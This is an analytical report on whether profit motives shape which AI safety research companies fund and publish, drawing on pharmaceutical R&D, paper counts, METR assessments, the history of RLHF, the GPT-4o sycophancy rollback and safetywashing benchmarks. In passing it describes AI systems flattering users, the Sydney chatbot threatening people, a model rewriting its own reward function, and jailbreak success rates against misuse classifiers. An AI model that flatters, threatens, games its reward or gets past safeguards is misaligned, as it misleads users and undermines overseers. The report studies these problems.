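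No company had a strong reason to pay for that trial. The makers of the new drugs stood to lose sales, and the makers of the cheap pills earned too little on each one. When several companies compete with a drug, each would rather a rival paid for the research that exposes the drug's faults. If the drugs are similar, bad news about one may also reduce sales of the others. AI companies face much the same incentives when deciding whether to fund research into dangers that all their models share.

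These cases show that valuable research can be almost impossible to sell, but they don't measure how much of it is never done. They also have other possible explanations. For example, hospitals that charge for each treatment can earn money from treating infections, which weakens their incentive to prevent them. Kapczynski and Syed reply that a hospital with better incentives would still struggle to recover its research costs once others copied the result.

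Their third case compares cholesterol-lowering drugs with changes in diet and exercise. Companies had spent heavily to show that more people should take the drugs, and very little on finding ways to build exercise into working life. A review of programmes to change people's habits found that they improved blood pressure and reduced smoking but had no effect on long-term mortality. Companies may therefore have stayed away partly because changing habits is hard. When companies neglect any kind of AI safety research, the reason may likewise be partly that the work is hard, and not only that it is unprofitable.

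### How firms protect their research

Medicine relies on patents more than most industries do. In the Yale survey, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives in over a hundred manufacturing industries how they protected the profits from new products and processes. The answers are informed opinions rather than measurements, as the researchers explain in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial R&D* (1988). Executives rated lead time, the advantage of being ahead of competitors, well above patents, and also rated good sales and service above them. They rated secrecy lowest for products and patents lowest for processes.

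*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on a similar survey that Carnegie Mellon University ran in 1994, with replies from 1,478 laboratories. Managers estimated what share of their innovations each method of protection had protected effectively. For products, secrecy and lead time each scored just over 50%, and patents scored lowest. For processes, which outsiders seldom see, secrecy scored clearly highest.

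Cohen and colleagues restricted their own sample to large firms and matched 33 industries to compare the surveys. The table shows in how many of those industries each method ranked first or second.

| | Yale survey, 1983 | Carnegie Mellon survey, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, for products | 0 | 24 |
| Patents, for products | 7 | 12 |
| Secrecy, for processes | 12 | 31 |
| Patents, for processes | 6 | 6 |

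Lead time ranked first or second for products in 18 of the 33 industries in 1994. Secrecy rated much higher that year than in the earlier Yale survey. The two surveys used different scales, but secrecy ranked just behind lead time in a 1995 American pilot survey with a scale like Yale's, so the rise is probably not just an effect of the wording. Managers in Japan, who answered the same questions as the Americans at about the same time, rated secrecy least effective and patents among the most effective.

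The Carnegie Mellon scores are also based on the number of innovations, regardless of their value. Patents that protect only one in ten of a firm's innovations could still protect most of its profits. A company can also combine methods, for example by keeping an invention secret during development and patenting it before launch.

The most common reason for not patenting was that competitors could legally invent a way round the patent. Many managers also worried that an application would reveal too much. Makers of computers and communications equipment relied mainly on lead time, while semiconductor firms used both secrecy and lead time. AI companies probably resemble these industries more than they resemble drug makers, although both surveys are decades old and covered only manufacturing.

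### What carries over to AI

The effect of patent terms probably doesn't carry over to AI, because an AI company that relies on secrecy and lead time doesn't lose years of protection while it waits for a clinical trial, as a drug company does. Companies' impatience might carry over, but nobody knows how much of the pattern in cancer research it explains.

Short lead times could also push companies towards research with quick returns. If rivals will catch up within a year, a company has more reason to fund a technique that improves its next model than one that may pay off in five years. This would favour preference tuning over slower interpretability research, even without patents or impatient managers.

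It is less clear how much protection secrecy offers. Training methods resemble industrial processes, because customers see the finished model but not how the company made it. Yet software is easy to copy, and Arrow's point about departing employees applies to AI researchers too. Cohen and colleagues mention non-compete clauses as one way to keep secrets, but California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce such clauses against employees.

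When competitors copy techniques quickly, preference tuning becomes less profitable, while threat research remains as unprofitable as before. Fast copying could therefore make safety research less skewed towards profitable techniques, but also reduce the total amount of it.

Kapczynski and Syed's argument applies better to AI because it doesn't depend on patents. A company that sells access to a model can charge for the preference tuning built into it, much as a drug company charges for the knowledge behind a pill. When the company discovers a danger, it has nothing comparable to sell. Kapczynski and Syed acknowledge that firms can also profit through lead time, branding and related services, but these still reward discoveries that help sell something.

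The evidence on surrogate endpoints suggests that better measurement could change what companies fund. Preference tuning offers quick feedback, but research on rare or distant harms has no equally convincing measure of success. Researchers could test this by finding a safety problem that had gained a trusted early measure, and checking whether companies then increased their work on it more than universities did.

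Companies may not pay to develop measures that their competitors can also use. The federally funded Framingham Heart Study identified blood pressure and cholesterol as major risk factors for heart disease, and regulators later accepted them as surrogate endpoints, which stand in for patient outcomes in drug trials. That helped every maker of heart drugs, so no single firm would have captured much of the benefit. A shared safety evaluation similarly benefits AI companies that did not pay for it. A poor surrogate can do harm by attracting investment to treatments that improve the measurement without helping patients.

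Some AI companies state public aims alongside commercial ones, which could make them behave more like public sponsors. If so, their choices should be less distorted than those of ordinary firms, though they may still prefer quick results, as public sponsors of cancer trials also did. But stated aims alone are weak evidence. Drug companies also say they exist to help patients, and the number of trials they ran still fell faster than the number of public trials as survival times lengthened.

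## What companies publish and what they withhold

Outsiders can examine a company's published papers more easily than the rest of its safety research. But the papers are a biased sample, because a profit-seeking company would publish threat research freely and withhold its most valuable training methods. They can still show whether companies do any open work on topics with little commercial appeal, and whether their choices differ from those of universities.

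### Eighty papers from three companies

Delaney and colleagues made the first direct count, covering papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They read through the three websites and searched titles on a preprint server for safety-related terms. They then used each paper's title and abstract to choose the category that fitted best, with a language model as a check.

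An error in Delaney and colleagues' code excluded some relevant papers from the first version. The corrected version, from September 2024, covers 80 papers. The last column of the table summarises how they expected each kind of research to affect the usefulness of a company's own systems, which is close to product value.

| Category | Papers | Expected effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better ways to train models on people's judgements) | 31 (39%) | Large, especially from RLHF |
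| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 (24%) | Indirect, but could be significant |
| Robustness | 10 (13%) | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 (11%) | Some lessons for making systems more capable |
| Power-seeking (whether systems try to gain resources or influence) | 3 (4%) | Could reduce it |
| Honest AI | 3 (4%) | Significant |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current methods that might be safer from the start) | 2 (3%) | Unlikely in the near future |
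| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 (3%) | Little |
| Model organisms | 1 (1%) | Little |
| Multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting) | 0 | Valuable as AI agents spread |
| Control (limiting the damage a model could do if it worked against its developer) | 0 | Little |

The table partly supports the claim that companies favour profitable techniques. The largest category includes RLHF, which made chatbots much more helpful, and most of the categories at the bottom would do little for sales. But interpretability comes second, although its economic benefits are indirect. Honesty research would make products more reliable, yet the companies published only three papers on it. They published none that mainly concerned multi-agent safety.

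Delaney and colleagues note that companies might not publish honesty research because it makes their systems more useful, which could explain why there are so few papers on it. By the same reasoning, companies should have published few papers on human feedback, the most useful category, yet there are many. If product value can lead to either many papers or few, the number of papers alone can't show whether companies favour techniques they can profit from.

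The human feedback category is also much broader than preference tuning. It includes debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments before a human judge, and other ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check. These methods were too undeveloped to improve the chatbots then on sale, so the 39% overstates the share of papers that served current products. Delaney and colleagues did expect companies to concentrate on methods that were ready to use, because these would pay off sooner and more reliably.

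Anthropic produced 12 of the papers on interpretability, the second-largest category in the table. Delaney and colleagues give the category's total as 19 in most places but 17 when discussing Anthropic's share, so the other two companies published either seven or five between them. They suggest that the high total may reflect Anthropic's values and history more than incentives that all companies share.

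### Why a company might avoid a topic

Besides usefulness, Delaney and colleagues considered reputation and regulation, and found that both can discourage safety research as well as encourage it. Publicity about deliberately misaligned models might alarm people who don't realise the models were made for safety research. A convincing demonstration of deception by a model could also lead to stricter rules. And if a company's own experiments had shown how its products might fail, a court might be more likely to find the company negligent when they did.

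Interpretability research also has mixed commercial effects. It impresses the technical staff a company wants to hire, although most customers never notice it. Companies may worry that progress would lead to burdensome rules sooner, since those rules depend on being able to explain a model's decisions. But if such rules are coming anyway, the company that understands its models best will have an advantage.

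Companies may do research on safety evaluations but make the tests too easy. Passing an evaluation can improve a company's reputation and satisfy regulators, and a company that designs its own evaluation has some control over the result. Paying an outside body to design the test only partly solves this, because companies may prefer evaluators whose tests are easier to pass. Nine papers on evaluations therefore show that companies were interested in the subject, but not that their tests were demanding.

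From this analysis Delaney and colleagues predicted that three areas would stay neglected unless governments, philanthropists or academics supported them:

- **Model organisms**, because of the risk to reputation and the lack of immediate economic benefit. They added that Anthropic had pioneered this research and might continue it anyway, as it has.
- **Multi-agent safety**, because when several companies' systems interact and cause harm, it may be unclear whom to blame. They still expected the topic to become more relevant to companies as AI agents spread.
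- **Safety by design**, because it needs long-term foundational work and would mean moving away from the methods on which the companies' products depend.

Delaney and colleagues expected some growth in research on honesty, unlearning, power-seeking and control. Their prediction for control is the most informative, because control has little product value unless it lets a company deploy a model it could not otherwise trust. They thought companies would adopt control if outside researchers showed that it worked, since they found nothing in the companies' incentives to prevent this. On this view, a weak incentive to work on a topic is a much smaller obstacle than a reason to avoid it. Under the simple profit argument, there would be little work in either case.

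### How much the first count missed

In *IAPS*, a post introducing the count to readers of the forum LessWrong, Stein-Perlman (2024) called paper counting crude because it ignores the papers' quality and sometimes misses valuable work in other forms. In the discussion that followed, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that the data missed about half of his team's output. He listed three missing papers and two blog posts of similar standard to material the count included for Anthropic. He also listed two papers that would qualify if interpretability were defined as generously as human feedback.

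Adding all seven items would raise interpretability from 24% to 30% of the total and lower human feedback from 39% to 36%. This probably overstates interpretability's share, because nobody searched as carefully for missing papers in the other categories. Human feedback would still be the largest category, but one person's check of one topic at one company would have cut its lead from 15 percentage points to 6.

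Delaney replied that neither search method had found these items, and that adding them afterwards would treat the companies inconsistently. The count included Anthropic's regular updates on its interpretability research because Anthropic's website described them as papers, and left out Google DeepMind's posts because that company had not described them as papers. The results therefore depend partly on how each company labels its work.

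The zeros should also be read with care, because a company could have done relevant work that wasn't counted. DeepMind had published *Melting Pot*, a set of tests for cooperation and similar behaviour among AI agents, and had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. The papers fell outside the count for reasons such as a first author from outside the company or a title without the right keywords. Each paper could also be counted in only one category. Delaney and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, which they describe as power-seeking research that overlaps with model organisms. The model organisms category had only one paper, so classifying a few such papers differently could have multiplied its total.

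A count of published papers doesn't show how the companies divided their effort, because a short research note counts as much as a project that occupied a large team for a year. Measuring effort would require knowing the staff time and computing power behind each paper, as well as the projects that never led to one.

### Companies compared with universities

Comparing companies with universities gives a rough check on whether profit or difficulty explains what companies leave out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* does this for papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington).

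The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They used keywords to find papers that might concern safety or reliability, then used an OpenAI model to check the results. That left 1,178 papers, which a model sorted into eight categories. The researchers divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received credit for half a paper.

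The researchers' main database contained no Anthropic papers, so they added papers from the company's website. They did the same for OpenAI. For both companies, they also used data collected by Delaney and colleagues. The two counts are therefore not fully independent, and an error in the earlier data could affect both.

By this measure, companies devoted 16% of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities. This is evidence against the idea that the profit motive drives safety out of company research altogether, but it doesn't show which kinds of safety work companies publish.

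The paper mainly criticises corporate research for concentrating on alignment and pre-release testing while paying little attention to what happens when people use the models. Papers on high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, made up 4% of all corporate generative AI papers and 6% of academic ones. The researchers found these papers by searching the whole sample for relevant words, and many were not about safety. Only 18% of the finance papers and 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research.

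The overall gap is small, but there are larger differences in both directions on some topics. The table shows the number of papers on each topic per 1,000 generative AI papers, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, factual errors and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medical settings | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5.2 | 14.8 |
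| Auditing, standards and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Sycophancy, persuasion, addiction and reward hacking | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Most of the overall gap comes from medicine and finance. Without them, the rates are about 34 per 1,000 for companies and 37 for universities. Universities have medical and business schools whose staff study hospitals and markets, so they would probably write more on these subjects whatever companies did. Product value doesn't explain the difference well, since hospitals and banks are among the customers AI companies want.

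The contrast between errors and misinformation better fits the claim that companies favour safety work their customers will pay for. Companies wrote about hallucinations and other errors at twice the rate of universities, but about misinformation at roughly a third of the universities' rate. A false answer directly harms the customer who receives it, who may then cancel a subscription, whereas spam or propaganda that a customer produces with a model mostly harms other people.

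This evidence is thin because the corporate figures are based on about 24 papers on errors and eight on misinformation over five years, and keywords are a rough guide to a paper's subject. The rates for sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour are nearly equal, although companies have an obvious reason to avoid studying whether their products flatter or manipulate people.

### Why universities are an imperfect comparison

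Nearly equal rates can have different causes. Companies have records of how people use their systems but may not want to publish evidence of harm that could help someone sue them. Academics have less to fear from such evidence but can rarely get the records. *Real-World Gaps* describes this lack of access as a serious barrier to independent research. With the same data, universities might study harm from products in use much more, which would widen the gap with companies.

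The two groups also overlap. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites two earlier studies. One found that 59% of papers on ethics and social effects in leading AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to large technology companies. The other found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Academics who hope for company grants or jobs may choose topics that companies like, which would make the influence of profit harder to detect.

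However, most papers on testing and evaluation, from both companies and universities, dealt with models before release, which is hard to blame on profit alone. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* estimated, in a rough check with two language models, that only 15% to 35% of these papers dealt substantively with models in use. The proportion seems to have been similar for companies and universities. Researchers at either can test a model on a fixed set of questions more easily than they can track its effects on millions of users.

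The paper blames beliefs as well as commerce. It argues that alignment research and evaluation both grew out of a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic future events, which shaped priorities at companies and later at universities. If this is right, much of the corporate interest in alignment comes from the convictions of people who would have done the work without a product to sell. The paper offers no test that could separate this influence from the profit motive.

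The study's categories are also poorly suited to testing the claim. The alignment category covers work to make models helpful and harmless, but also research on deception and power-seeking, so it combines the most profitable safety work with some of the least profitable. The testing and evaluation category includes ordinary performance measurements, which developers need for commercial reasons. The researchers left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's risks and the tests they ran on it. A company that reported its evaluations mainly in system cards would therefore appear to do very little evaluation.

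The corporate averages mostly reflect one company's papers. After the adjustment for authorship, Google DeepMind, counted together with the rest of Google, accounted for 969 of the 1,527 corporate papers, compared with 62 for Anthropic and 64 for OpenAI. If Anthropic had doubled its work on misinformation, the corporate average would hardly have changed.

Counting citations instead of papers gives the smaller companies more weight. Other researchers cited the average corporate paper 78 times and the average academic paper 22 times, and OpenAI's papers averaged 278. Alignment and testing accounted for most of the companies' influence on safety research. But citations measure attention, which product value attracts, so a training method that thousands of developers use will collect more citations than a warning that only a few specialists can act on. The citation data also has a large gap,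 because it omits about 13,000 citations to a leading OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback, compared with 17,709 for all the company's other papers in the sample.

### Fewer papers and redacted reports

Neither count can show what companies withheld, but there are some signs that they have been publishing less. *Real-World Gaps* found a fairly broad fall in generative AI publications between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind.

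A *Financial Times* report by Heikkilä and Morris suggested that Google DeepMind might be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. DeepMind had also been changing from a pure research laboratory into the home of Google's Gemini products.

Competition can't explain the whole decline, because publications also dropped noticeably at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no chatbots to protect. Gaps in the database may account for part of the decline. The figures cover all generative AI research, so they don't show whether DeepMind held back safety work.

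A company can also publish as much as before but in different places. Gnewuch and Ruas studied nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that the share acknowledging industry funding fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. They suggest that large technology companies may be moving to their own publication channels. If so, counting only conference papers would make these companies look more secretive than they are.

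Direct evidence of withholding comes from outsiders who have seen both the public and private versions of a company's work. METR, which evaluates the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, has piloted risk assessments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It depends on companies for access to their models and agrees with them what it may reveal.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended significantly on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that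 could accelerate other AI developers."

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the withheld evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

Companies seem to have removed less from an earlier assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, none of the four companies withheld information that was important to the conclusions. The contrast suggests that companies guard evidence about faster research more closely than evidence about misbehaviour, although two assessments with different aims are a limited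 basis for comparison.

### Secrets from rivals and secrets from attackers

In the small economic model, a company loses nothing by publishing threat research. Anthropic's redactions show how that assumption can fail. Evidence that AI is speeding up research is a warning to the public, but details of how the speed-up works could help a competitor achieve the same thing. The more they would help, the stronger the company's commercial reason to withhold them.

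Anthropic's explanation fits more than one motive. A company might keep such details from its rivals to protect its lead, or because it thinks faster AI development is dangerous whoever does it. The redactions also concern the pace of research rather than a safety technique, so they are weak evidence about which techniques companies prefer.

Whether a company privately shares the details of a defence with its rivals would be better evidence of why it withholds them from the public than anything it publishes. If it withholds them so that criminals can't defeat the defence, it has no reason to hide them from other developers who need the same defence and can keep the secret. A company protecting a commercial advantage might show the details to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, but not to a competitor.

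Companies may also withhold information to avoid embarrassment, which should make them reluctant to show it even to trusted outsiders. However, Anthropic has given METR considerable access. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and reviewed both the redactions and the argument. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could also draw on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of another report.

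Access of this kind has led to public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic probably would not have allowed the review if its main aim were to avoid criticism.

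Companies withhold some robustness research for fear that attackers would use it, which can distort paper counts even if profit plays no part. Suppose companies published nine-tenths of their interpretability studies but only half of their robustness studies. The 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness papers would then represent about 21 and 20 studies, so companies would have done almost equal amounts of work in the two areas despite publishing nearly twice as many interpretability papers.

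### What companies give away

Companies have also published safety methods with obvious product value. Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against a written set of principles, in a 2022 paper that any competitor could read. The method reduces the need for human judgements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Publishing it counts against the idea that companies keep every profitable technique secret, but rivals already knew how to do RLHF and might soon have worked out the method themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also credits applied alignment research with helping to make Anthropic and OpenAI prominent, so the companies gained something in return.

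Other releases had less to do with current products. More than a thousand teams entered Google DeepMind's open competition for new unlearning methods. OpenAI published a method that used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons did in a much older model, GPT-2. These projects helped outside researchers, and the companies gave up little competitive advantage, as the publishing rule predicts.

Joint testing is riskier for a company, because a competitor may find something embarrassing. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published the results of safety tests they had run on the other's models. The models were already available to the public, so neither company had to reveal its training methods. The exercise shows that rivals can cooperate on evaluation when they don't have to share commercial secrets.

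Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to explain by profit. Anthropic researchers published evidence that people sometimes prefer a well-written, agreeable answer to a correct one, and that training on human preferences probably encourages models to flatter. This exposed a fault in the technique that had made chatbots commercially successful, including Anthropic's own. Publishing it did not put Anthropic at a particular disadvantage, because its rivals used the same technique, and a company that understood the fault could try to correct it. But the finding would have been valuable for Anthropic's products even if the company had kept it private.

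## How preference tuning and refusal training became product features

Preference tuning began as safety research, several years before anyone used it to sell a chatbot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good behaviour. Engineers normally write a formula for the reward, but nobody knows how to write one for a task like cleaning a table. A crude formula may teach the system to score well without doing what people wanted, and the researchers linked this to wider fears about AI systems with the wrong objectives.

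Researchers asked people to compare pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game. A reward model learned to predict which clip people would prefer. If it gives the clips scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The system controlling the robot or playing the game then learned to earn high scores from the reward model. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

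### From backflips to ChatGPT

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that had learned to continue text but often ignored instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the result InstructGPT. They trained it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
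2. Contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The language model practised on more prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm steered it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the tuned model was as large as GPT-3, the contractors preferred it 85% of the time. The final tuning run for the large model used less than 2% of the computing that went into training GPT-3. For the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, tuning a model was a much cheaper way to improve it than making it bigger.

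The safety gains were less consistent. When the model was supposed to use only the text supplied, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic, and it was no less biased. Tuning had made the model better at following instructions, which helps customers more reliably than it protects anyone else.

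Ouyang and colleagues wrote openly about commercial incentives. They used the term "alignment tax" for any performance a model loses through alignment, and warned that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." They regarded RLHF's low tax as good news for safety, because companies would have little reason to avoid using it.

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained to hold conversations using a similar method. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. By then any competitor could read how the method worked, how many examples OpenAI had used and how much computing it took. Staff also carried the knowledge between companies. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind and the InstructGPT paper at OpenAI, and by 2026 he was publishing alignment research at Anthropic. Product value therefore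 explains the method's spread much better than secrecy does.

### Would someone else have built it?

Some safety researchers think their colleagues should never have developed RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on it at OpenAI. He argued that researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could make progress on harder problems. More ambitious proposals, such as debate between AI systems, use much of the same machinery. With a working system, researchers can also observe failures that they could otherwise only argue about.

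Critics replied that RLHF hides a model's faults by teaching it to look well behaved. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that companies would have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes.

The other main criticism was that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano thought RLHF had added little to revenue so far, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought others would have developed it once it became valuable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

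A commenter on the post, whom Christiano calls Oliver, estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano attributed ChatGPT's success to a free, convenient chat window and to the public's surprise at how good language models already were. They disagreed less once it became clear that Oliver meant $10 billion out of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano then estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Oliver thought 8 to 16 weeks was closer.

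Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, began threatening users. Oliver accepted another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could determine whether a company can sell a product. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Another participant suggested that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but does much more to prevent bad ones, which may matter most when a company decides whether to release a model. None of them knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney, so the episode did not settle the argument.

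The order of events matters more to the claim about profit than the number of weeks. Christiano says his team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and Oliver agreed that safety had motivated the people who built it. Profit therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI started this research. But it may well explain why RLHF, out of all the techniques safety researchers have proposed, became standard in every chatbot, and why work on human feedback made up 39% of the safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted.

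Even this weaker version has a rival explanation. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up work had gone poorly with models the size of GPT-3 and started to succeed with later ones. Preference tuning became more practical and more profitable at the same time, so its history can't show which change attracted investment.

### The update that users liked too much

Preference tuning's tendency to encourage flattery became a public problem in 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

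Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in the test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off and was too eager to validate people. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

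Users soon mocked the new model for praising absurd business ideas, and OpenAI acted within days. Commercial pressure therefore helped correct the mistake as well as cause it. But the correction was only partial, because OpenAI returned to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

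OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when users seemed happy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the missing test, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that work part of its release process. But Anthropic also sells a chatbot, so commercial incentives alone can't explain why only one of the two companies had a test ready.

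Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died, so more was at stake than annoyed customers. An update that was live for only a few days can't account for all of these cases, and there is no comparison group to show how many would have happened without the chatbot.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside experts judged safer. Some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is unusually direct evidence of a conflict between a safety improvement and a commercial target. But it concerns only one company, and OpenAI kept the safer model.

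Ouyang and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2022, when they wrote that a customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was a problem across the industry, and that fully solving it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

### Paying to turn customers away

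A model that is good at following instructions will also follow harmful ones, as InstructGPT did when people asked it for toxic text. Many companies therefore use misuse classifiers as well as refusal training. The classifiers are separate systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous.

Most of the people these defences protect are not customers, but the defences have drawbacks for customers. A chemist with a legitimate question about a toxin may be refused, and each check uses computing power. In early 2025 Anthropic published figures for its classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and raised the computing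 power needed to run the model by 24%.

A company has selfish reasons to spend that much on protecting strangers. In the small economic model, a firm bears five cents of each dollar of harm. The share could be much higher for a weapons attack that investigators traced to a particular chatbot, because the company would face lawsuits, new regulation and perhaps the loss of its business. Companies also make promises that are awkward to break. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its classifiers for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a danger threshold in the company's own safety policy.

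Companies may be more likely to drop a refusal if it costs them more sales. OpenAI barred developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, after staff had worried about people becoming dependent on an app that offered AI companions. In October 2025, when its growth was under pressure, it announced plans to allow erotic conversations for adults. We would expect this change if companies put profit first when a refusal mainly frustrates paying users. But it doesn't prove that profit overrode safety, because some employees had argued all along that adults should decide for themselves.

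Companies still differ in how well their safeguards work. The security company Gray Swan tests them with prompts designed to get round refusals. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 against Astra would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

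### Safety that comes with a better model

If a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a company can report progress on safety just by improving its product. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how often safety scores rise with capability.

The researchers first collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, and they used each model's value on it as that model's capabilities score.

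Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, zero means no relationship, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They counted anything below 40% as low.

Two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences correlated strongly with capability tests. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that an AI judge marks, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between two anonymous models. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, about the same as with these supposed measures of alignment. Benchmarks for sycophancy, power-seeking and knowledge useful for making weapons had low or negative correlations with capability, so greater capability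 would not fix those problems by itself and might make some of them worse.

The study is more useful as a guide to where safetywashing is possible than as proof that companies do it, because it compares test results, not budgets. A high correlation also doesn't show that preference tuning makes models more capable. The companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on tuning, which would produce the correlation even if tuning added nothing to capability.

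The 2024 results cover models that are now old, but later work supports the basic distinction. In 2025 several of the same researchers released MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

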